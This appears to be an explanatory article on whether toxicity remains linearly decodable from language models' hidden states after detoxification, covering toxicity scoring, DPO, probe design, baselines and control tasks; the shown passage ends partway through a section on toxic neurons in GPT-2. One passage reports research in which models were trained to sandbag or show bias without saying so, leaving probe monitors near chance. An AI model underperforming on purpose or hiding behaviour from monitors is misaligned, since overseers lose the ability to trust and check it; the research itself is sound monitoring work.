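# Toxicity remains linearly decodable in language models after detoxification

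## Background: toxic text, detoxification and hidden states

Toxic text, in this field, means text likely to make people leave a discussion, such as insults, slurs or threats. Detoxification is any change to a language model's data, weights, activations or decoding that makes it produce less toxic text. Developers usually judge detoxification by what the model writes. But researchers often find that a linear probe can still classify text as toxic or non-toxic from a detoxified model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these states while the model's weights stay fixed.

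In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, an open Google model, to prefer its own less toxic replies to hostile online comments. Across three versions of the training, the share of toxic replies fell from 0.23 to between 0.11 and 0.15. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models still reached an AUC between 0.770 and 0.992. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run per version, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but even the lowest AUC is well above guessing.

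This leftover signal might make it easier for abusive text to return. It might also give developers something to monitor and steer with. Which of these is right depends on what has survived inside the model, and working that out requires understanding the model's internal workings.

### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a learned vector of *d* numbers. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it:

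$$h^{\text{mid}}_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \text{FFN}_\ell(h^{\text{mid}}_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$. The attention block, Attn, also reads the hidden states of earlier tokens and copies information from them, so the hidden state at the last word of an insult comes to reflect the whole insult. The feed-forward block, FFN, works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons compares the hidden state with a learned pattern and adds a fixed vector, its value vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers in each hidden state and 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward block.

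After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. Leaving out a normalization step, the formula is

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h_L)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v \cdot h_L)}$$

where $u_w$ is a learned vector for token $w$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the whole computation starts again.

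So the probability of a slur depends on the dot product between the final hidden state and the slur's vector. A linear probe also takes a dot product, but with a different vector and at any layer, so it can detect toxicity even when a slur is unlikely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and note that information added by one layer persists unless another layer deletes it. They also found that the vectors $u_w$ mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for information that has little effect on the next word. Most of their analysis concerns attention-only models of at most two layers, so it shows how a toxicity signal could remain after the toxic behaviour is gone, but only measurements on detoxified models can establish that it does.

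### How researchers score toxicity

Researchers measure toxicity with automatic classifiers because models produce too many outputs to read by hand. For most of the past decade, the usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, with separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment has two conditions: the comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it must be likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so the classifier learned a slightly broader concept than the published one.

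Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built the field's standard test on Perspective. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of them toxic in themselves. A model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and the worst continuation counts. Averaged over $N$ prompts, this gives the expected maximum toxicity:

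$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le j \le 25} t(y_{ij})$$

where $t(y_{ij})$ is the toxicity score of the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$. A companion measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts on which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The original GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, with toxicity probabilities of 0.88 and 0.48. These are worst-case measures and should not be read as rates. If each continuation had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, a batch of 25 would contain at least one toxic text about 72% of the time.

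Much of the work on model internals uses a smaller "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that draw extremely toxic text from ordinary models. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 prompts on which all five of their unmodified models produced at least one continuation at the 0.9 level. Many such prompts are already toxic, while others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". A score on this subset is therefore a poor guide to toxicity in everyday use, and it is often not an expected maximum. For example, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) uses one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token.

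Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalized it against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, but only about a 32% chance in a corpus where 5% of texts are toxic, assuming the toxic and harmless texts are each similar to those in the dataset.

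Perspective has also changed over time, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the models in HELM, a widely used public benchmark, with a newer version of the service and got a different ranking. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon's team rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore comparable only if someone has rescored the texts. This will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. The service still runs in early December 2026, but new users have been unable to apply since February.

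Many researchers already use Detoxify, an open classifier that they can download and keep fixed. This prevents the drift, but not the errors common to automatic classifiers. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognize. Probe results inherit these errors because a probe trained on a classifier's labels learns to predict those labels, whether or not they are correct.

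### Five families of detoxification

Published overviews divide the methods in different ways. Sorting them by the point at which they intervene gives five families:

1. Filtering training data removes or rewrites toxic text before a model learns from it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote toxic passages and trained GPT2-XL further on the result, which cut its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20 by Detoxify's scores.
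2. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, either on non-toxic text or on pairs of better and worse replies. Further training on non-toxic web text took GPT-2 from 0.75 to 0.57 on the toxic prompts of Gehman and colleagues.
3. Weight editing changes a model's parameters directly. Task arithmetic, one of the methods that *UniDetox* (2025) reviews, moves the weights in the direction opposite to toxicity.
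4. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds or subtracts a vector in the hidden states while the model generates text. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) finds suitable vectors with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once.
5. Changing the decoding alters the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them. The crudest version sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero, and in the tests of Gehman and colleagues it lowered GPT-2's 0.75 only to 0.68.

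Some methods fit more than one category. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the hidden states at every decoding step. Gehman and colleagues classed it as a decoding method, whereas *UniDetox* treats it as a mixture of decoding control and model editing. In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, PPLM reached 0.52 on the same toxic prompts, the lowest figure, but needed 14 seconds per generation against 0.2 for plain GPT-2. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method closest to steering, which intervenes earlier than PPLM by slightly shifting the prompt's embeddings. It uses trial generations to estimate which shift will make the continuation less toxic.

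### The DPO loss

Much of the research on what detoxification leaves behind concerns one fine-tuning method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a standard aim, which is to raise a reward $r(x,y)$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model $\pi$ that best meets this aim satisfies

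$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a common model of choice, puts the probability that a judge prefers reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the subtraction, and the negative logarithm of what remains, averaged over the data, is the loss:

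$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho^+ - \rho^-)\big)\big], \qquad \rho^{\pm} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm} \mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply (here the less toxic one) and $y^-$ the rejected reply.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset of such triples.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole reply.
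- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from before DPO.
- $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ measure how much likelier the preferred and the rejected reply have become than they were under the reference model; a negative value means less likely.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Wehner and Fritz used 0.1.

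At the first training step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of replies, not on hidden states. Any internal change that shifts those probabilities towards the preferred replies lowers the loss, which has no term for whether toxicity can be decoded. A surviving toxicity signal therefore does not mean that DPO has failed at its objective. Changing the weights can still disturb the hidden states, so the signal is not guaranteed to survive.

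### Weights, activations and outputs

Three different things can survive detoxification, and each calls for its own measurement.

| What may survive | How to measure it | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that can promote toxic words | Compare the parameters before and after, and check which words they promote | Whether any input still triggers them |
| Activations from which toxicity can be read | Apply a probe to the hidden states | Whether the model uses that information when it writes |
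| Toxic output | Score a sample of generated text | What other prompts or further training would bring out |

Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment shows how far the first and third can diverge. After DPO, the model's toxicity score on the challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value (1 means the same direction). The value vectors that promote toxic words remained, but the corresponding neurons fired less strongly.

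The word "activation" can mislead because it refers to both the firing strength of a single neuron and the whole hidden state. A few toxic neurons can become less active while a probe that reads all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state still separates toxic from harmless text. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) stress in *Aligned Probing* that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

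The evidence on the activations themselves conflicts. Waldis and colleagues examined a version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, after DPO had lowered its expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.33. Their probes recovered substantially less about toxicity than they had from the original model, especially in the upper layers. The probes also recovered less about input length, which suggests that DPO had disturbed the hidden states generally rather than toxicity alone. Wehner and Fritz also used DPO, but their probes reached AUCs as high as 0.992. The two teams used different models and different measures. Waldis and colleagues correlated predicted with actual toxicity scores, whereas Wehner and Fritz measured how well a probe ranks toxic replies above harmless ones. A probe's predictions can become less precise and still rank most toxic replies above harmless ones.

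## Training a toxicity probe and reading its result

Waldis and colleagues found a weakened toxicity signal after DPO, while Wehner and Fritz found a strong one. Part of this difference may come from the probes rather than the models, because a probe's score depends on the texts, labels, tokens and layer researchers choose.

### The recipe

Wehner and Fritz followed a fairly typical procedure:

1. Choose texts. They took comments with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments from online discussions. Gemma-3-1B wrote a reply to each one, and every probe got 500 samples.
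2. Label them. A classifier from the Detoxify package scored each reply, and replies at 0.5 or above counted as toxic.
3. Collect hidden states. They recorded the hidden state at every layer for each token of the reply, up to 64 tokens.
4. Average over tokens. This gave one vector per layer for each reply. The tokens of the prompt stayed out of the average.
5. Fit a logistic regression. They fitted one per layer and kept the layer with the best AUC on validation texts, which was layer 20.
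6. Set a threshold and test. They used 50 further samples to find the most accurate threshold, then measured the probe on unseen text.

In symbols, a reply of $T$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ gets the score $z$ and the toxicity probability $p$:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad z = w\cdot\bar h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in the DPO loss. Fitting the probe means finding the vector $w$ and the number $b$ that minimize

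$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. Researchers usually rescale each number in $\bar h$ to mean zero and unit variance first.

The vector $w$ is one of many toxicity directions in the same hidden states that rank toxic text about equally well. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 samples, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25.

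### How the choices change the question

A probe on the hidden states of a prompt tests whether the model distinguishes abusive input from harmless input. Detoxification need not remove that ability, since a polite answer to an insult may depend on it. A probe on replies tests whether the hidden states differ between abusive and harmless replies. Waldis and colleagues separate these questions by probing prompts and replies in four combinations.

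Probing models on their own replies has two drawbacks. A detoxified model writes different replies from the original, so a before-and-after comparison mixes changes in the hidden states with changes in the texts. Toxic examples also become scarce. At a toxicity rate of 0.11, a sample of 100 replies contains only about 11 toxic ones, so the AUC depends on very few toxic examples. Feeding the same fixed set of texts to both models solves both problems, but the hidden states then come from reading text rather than writing it.

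The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. EleutherAI's *attention probes* lists the usual options (scoring each token separately, averaging, or using only the last token) and proposes a learned weighting instead. Because the probe is linear, its score on the averaged activations is the average of its token scores. If one token scores 30 and 29 others score 0, the text scores 1, so averaging can hide a single slur in a long reply. A last-token probe avoids this dilution but depends on the attention blocks having carried the information forward. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the probe reads one position just before the model's reply begins. A toxicity probe at that position could use only what the model had computed before writing the reply.

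Researchers who pick the best of dozens of layers using the same texts they report results on will get an inflated score, so the recipe uses separate validation texts to choose the layer. Detoxification can also change which layer is best, so a low score at layer 20 of the detoxified model would not show that the signal had disappeared from layers 10 or 15.

Whether to reuse the old probe or train a new one probably matters most. A frozen probe tests whether toxicity still lies along the old direction. If the detoxification trained against some probes, a held-out one tests whether the signal also survived along directions that were not targets. A retrained probe tests whether any direction will do. The two kinds of score are most informative together:

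| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The signal survives along roughly the old direction |
| Low AUC | High AUC | The signal survives along a different direction |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | The signal has weakened, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| High AUC | Low AUC | The retrained probe had too few or too noisy examples |

The odd-looking result in the last row does occur. Retraining could always have found the old direction again, so a worse score points to a problem with the new probe. In one of Wehner and Fritz's models, held-out probes reached 0.866 and retrained ones only 0.770, which suggests that the lower figure understates how linearly decodable toxicity was.

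### When every score shifts

A monitor with a fixed threshold can fail even when a probe's scores still separate toxic from harmless texts. Suppose the probe scores two toxic texts 2 and 3 and two harmless texts 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. If detoxification then lowers every score by 2, the monitor misses both toxic texts, but a threshold of -0.5 would still separate the two groups.

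| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | Toxic texts above 1.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| After | −2, −1 | 0, 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 |

The frozen threshold now flags none of the texts. But both toxic texts still score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC is still 1, and a new threshold of −0.5 restores perfect detection.

This holds for any number of texts and dimensions. Suppose detoxification adds one constant vector $c$ to all hidden states. Their averages shift by $c$ as well, and a probe with the same direction $w$ and the adjusted constant $b' = b - w\cdot c$ gives

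$$w\cdot(\bar h + c) + b' = w\cdot\bar h + b$$

Every text gets exactly the score it had before, so linear separability is unchanged for any $c$. In the example, $w\cdot c = -2$. Steering with a fixed vector adds such a $c$, so at the layer where it acts, and for the same text, it cannot make toxicity harder for a retrained probe to decode.

The shift has to be the same for toxic and harmless texts. If only the toxic scores had dropped by 2, both groups would score 0 and 1, and the AUC along that direction would be 0.5. If the hidden states are instead rotated or stretched by a reversible linear transformation, some new direction recovers the old scores exactly. But the frozen probe may then rank texts badly, and changing its threshold won't fix that.

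Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned a model directly against a probe's score. They believe this lowered the scores roughly uniformly and kept toxic and non-toxic examples in the same order, so that refitting the threshold restored much of the accuracy. They do not report the score distributions that would confirm this. A high AUC after detoxification does not guarantee that a deployed monitor's old threshold still works.

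### Why high accuracy can be cheap

Toxicity is easy to decode because much of it is visible in the input. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) masked words in a sentence one at a time, starting with the most toxic, until a classifier put the probability of toxicity below 0.25. In "you're a complete idiot if that's what you think", masking one word was enough. A probe that detects the word "idiot" would classify this sentence correctly, and so would a list of insults used without a language model.

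Single words matter more for some kinds of toxicity than for others. Waldis and colleagues compared the toxicity score of each text with that of its most toxic word. For profanity and sexually explicit language, the word scored higher on average than the whole text. For insults, identity attacks and threats, the word scored about the same or lower on average, which means that context contributes more. A word list should therefore do well on profanity and worse on threats, so beating the list on threats is stronger evidence that a probe uses context than matching it on profanity.

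The same problem affects probes for malicious requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared such probes with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on test texts from the datasets they were trained on, and the classifier reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes caught fewer than half of the malicious requests from two unseen datasets, and in one case caught none.

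The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4B classified only 24.4% of the rewritten requests from one dataset as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 82.7%. This suggests the probe had learned the dataset's phrasing more than the harmfulness of its requests. Toxicity depends on wording even more than malice does, so word counts are probably at least as strong a baseline for toxicity probes as for malice probes.

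Three baselines show how much of a probe's score comes from the words alone:

- A word list or word-count classifier uses the text and no hidden states.
- A probe on raw embeddings uses the vectors that the model looks up before any layer has run.
- A probe on an untrained network uses hidden states computed with random weights, which scramble the information about words without destroying it.

These baselines can be strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built on a recurrent network instead of a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on a trained layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used the same word vectors. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, decoded verb tense with 82% accuracy from a sentence model that started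 with pretrained word embeddings, but with only 61% accuracy when the embeddings started out random. Chance was 50%, so most of the decodable information about tense came from the pretrained embeddings.

For a detoxified model, the probe's margin over the baseline matters more than its AUC alone. If the AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.92 after detoxification, and raw embeddings alone give 0.90, the margin shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02 even though the AUC drops by only 0.05. Most of the remaining performance then comes from information about which words are in the text, which any model that can still process text will have.

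Probes sometimes beat every text-only classifier they are compared with. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a user's query called for. They got 94% of ordinary test queries fully right, against 83% to 86% for the text-only classifiers. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the text-only classifiers to between 36% and 39%. The gap roughly doubled on these harder queries, which makes them the more informative test.

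### Removing the textual evidence

Another approach is to remove the text that gives a behaviour away and test the probe on the rest. The 2026 study *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this with probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The researchers filtered out tokens such as a system prompt asking for the behaviour or a passage of reasoning that mentioned it. AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, AUC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

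*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 study of probes for malicious intent, reports an even steeper fall. AUC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. A probe with no information would score near 0.5, so an AUC this low means that the probe systematically ranked the remaining text in the wrong order, and reversing its scores would give an AUC above 0.90. The result shows that the probe depended on particular words, but not that the hidden states contained nothing else.

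Neither result carries over directly to toxicity. A model can sandbag without leaving evidence in the text, but an insult exists only in the text, so removing all the evidence would also remove the toxicity. The test is well suited to one situation, in which a detoxified model replies politely to an abusive comment and a probe on the reply still indicates toxicity. Since the reply contains no abuse, the probe may be picking up information about the comment's wording that the attention blocks copied forward. Masking the slurs in the comment would test this. If the signal disappears, the model had retained little more than the words, but if it persists, the hidden states reflect hostility that the words alone do not convey.

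### Control tasks and selectivity

Baselines test where the information comes from. There is also the worry that the probe learned the task by itself, from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every context. Nothing in the language explains these labels, so a probe can reproduce them only by memorizing words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

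$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. This is one of the main reasons for preferring linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probing.

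*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, points out that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole texts, such as toxicity. A control that shuffles the toxic and harmless labels among texts reveals little. With 500 texts and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of its training texts perfectly. On unseen texts the shuffled labels follow no rule, so the control AUC is near 0.5 whatever the model contains.

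A better control shuffles labels only among examples that match on the suspected shortcut, so the shortcut remains as predictive as before. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained a control probe on labels shuffled only among states at the same position and subtracted its AUC from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, averaged 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

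The equivalent control for toxicity would shuffle labels among texts that contain the same explicit word. A probe trained on these labels could learn which words tend to be toxic, but not which uses of them are. If raw AUC held steady after detoxification but selectivity (the real probe's advantage over this control) fell, the model would still encode the slur but no longer encode whether someone was using it or quoting it.

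### Description length

AUC and accuracy record how well a probe does in the end and not how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Alice has the texts' hidden states and labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, she sends the first $t_1$ labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ cut-off points $t_1 < \dots < t_S$, the total cost is

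$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for hidden states, $y$ for labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.6 costs 0.74.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts, each toxic or harmless, and the first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If detoxification makes the signal harder to find, so that the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 texts and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is about 471 bits. A probe trained on the full dataset might perform equally well in both cases, but the longer code shows that the probe needs far more examples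 to detect toxicity in the detoxified model.

Voita and Titov show that accuracy and compression can lead to opposite conclusions. On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Taken at face value, this would mean that the layer encodes noise better than grammar. But with their other coding method, the random labels needed 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. For toxicity, Waldis and colleagues used both selectivity and compression to check the pattern in their probe results across layers, and the checks supported it.

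### Human labels, classifier labels and their biases

A probe trained on a classifier's labels inherits the classifier's errors, but human labels also differ in what they measure. In Civil Comments, the toxicity score is the share of annotators who found a comment toxic, so a probe trained on it predicts that share. In the Wikipedia comments that Wang, Sudhakar and Ji also used, the label is the majority verdict. The team also discarded toxic examples that their classifier was unsure about, which makes any probe look more accurate, because ambiguous texts are the hardest to classify.

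Classifier labels contain systematic errors. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji cite earlier findings that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless sentences that mention protected groups (Dixon and colleagues, 2018) or use speech patterns associated with those groups, such as minority dialects (Sap and colleagues, 2019). Both biases arise because the group or the dialect co-occurs with toxic labels in the training data. To reduce them, the team chose a classifier trained on data that balanced toxic and non-toxic mentions of protected groups, which addresses the bias against mentions more directly than the bias against dialects.

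When a probe is trained and tested on labels with the same bias, reproducing that bias raises its AUC, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. Wehner and Fritz used one classifier both to label the probes' training texts and to measure the toxicity of the detoxified models. In one version of the detoxification training, they also used it to choose the preferred replies. Any systematic error in the classifier therefore affects all of these steps.

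To test whether the probe confuses dialect or identity with toxicity, one can run it on harmless texts in a minority dialect and on harmless texts that mention protected groups, and count the false alarms. If the probe on a detoxified model produces many, part of the surviving "toxicity signal" is a signal of dialect or identity. If false alarms fall after detoxification, the model may have stopped associating the dialect with abuse, or all the scores may only have shifted down past the old threshold. Comparing AUC before and after detoxification on dialect texts alone, carefully labeled by humans, would separate these two explanations.

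### Decodable does not mean used

Even if a probe passes all these tests, it shows only that the information is present. Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, and the probe's training doesn't involve the model's own task.

Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated the gap using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes nevertheless decoded tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. In a synthetic version, they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it was irrelevant to the task, and probes still detected it well above chance. Since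 neural networks keep information that their task does not require, it is unsurprising that a model would retain some of what it learned about toxicity from web text after training that rewards politer replies.

Testing for use requires an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the hidden states and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. For a probe direction $\hat w$ of length 1, the removal is

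$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Removing that information took 36 directions and did not hurt word prediction, where accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on a property.

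The repetition is essential because removing a single direction is not a test of necessity, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle. Wehner and Fritz's ten probe directions had so little in common that deleting one of them from a model would probably leave toxicity easy to decode along the others.

The full test would compare a detoxified model's output before and after the removal, with the removal of random directions as a control. If the output became more toxic, the model had been using the signal to avoid abuse, and erasing it would be a mistake. If the output became less toxic, the remaining abuse had depended on the signal. If the output changed no more than it did when random directions were removed, the model was not using the signal at that layer, although an earlier layer might already have used it.

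## How DPO lowers toxicity while barely changing the weights

How well a probe works after DPO depends on what DPO did to the hidden states. Any change that makes polite replies more likely lowers the DPO loss, so researchers must compare models before and after training to see which changes occur. Lee and colleagues were the first to do this for toxicity, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They concluded that its toxic neurons fired less strongly because the hidden states had shifted. Later work on larger models confirmed that the weights hardly change, but traced most of the drop in toxicity to other neurons.

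### Keys, values and the words they promote

Researchers call the learned pattern that a neuron compares with the hidden state its key vector, $k_i$. Together with the value vectors $v_i$, the keys determine the output of a feed-forward block, which is a sum over its $n$ neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \text{GELU}(k_i\cdot h)$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. The function GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns negative numbers into negative numbers close to zero, never below about −0.17. Its formula is $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

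A value vector has as many entries as a hidden state, so it can be multiplied with the same token vectors $u_w$ that turn the final hidden state into word probabilities. If no later layer interferes, and leaving out normalization again, adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream changes the probability of token $w$ as follows:

$$p(w \mid h + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(u_w\cdot h)\,\exp(m_i\, u_w\cdot v_i)$$

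Suppose $u_w\cdot v_i$ is 1.5 for some insult $w$. If the neuron's activation is 2, it multiplies the insult's weight in the next-token formula by $e^{2 \times 1.5} = e^3$, about 20, whereas an activation of 0 leaves that weight unchanged.

The product $u_w\cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input text, so researchers can compute it for every token in the vocabulary and rank the tokens by the result. The top tokens are the ones the neuron promotes, and the key vector determines when it promotes them. Lee and colleagues took this method, called projecting the value vector onto the vocabulary, from Geva and colleagues (2022). For neurons in early layers, the ranking is only a rough guide because many later layers can still transform the neuron's output.

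In GPT-2 medium, neuron 770 of layer 19 promotes common swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Other neurons promote insults that aren't swear words, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" (neuron 771 of layer 12) and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" (neuron 255 of layer 16).

### Finding the toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues found these neurons with a linear probe on the final layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens. They trained the probe on 561,808 online comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, and it classified 94% of the validation comments correctly.

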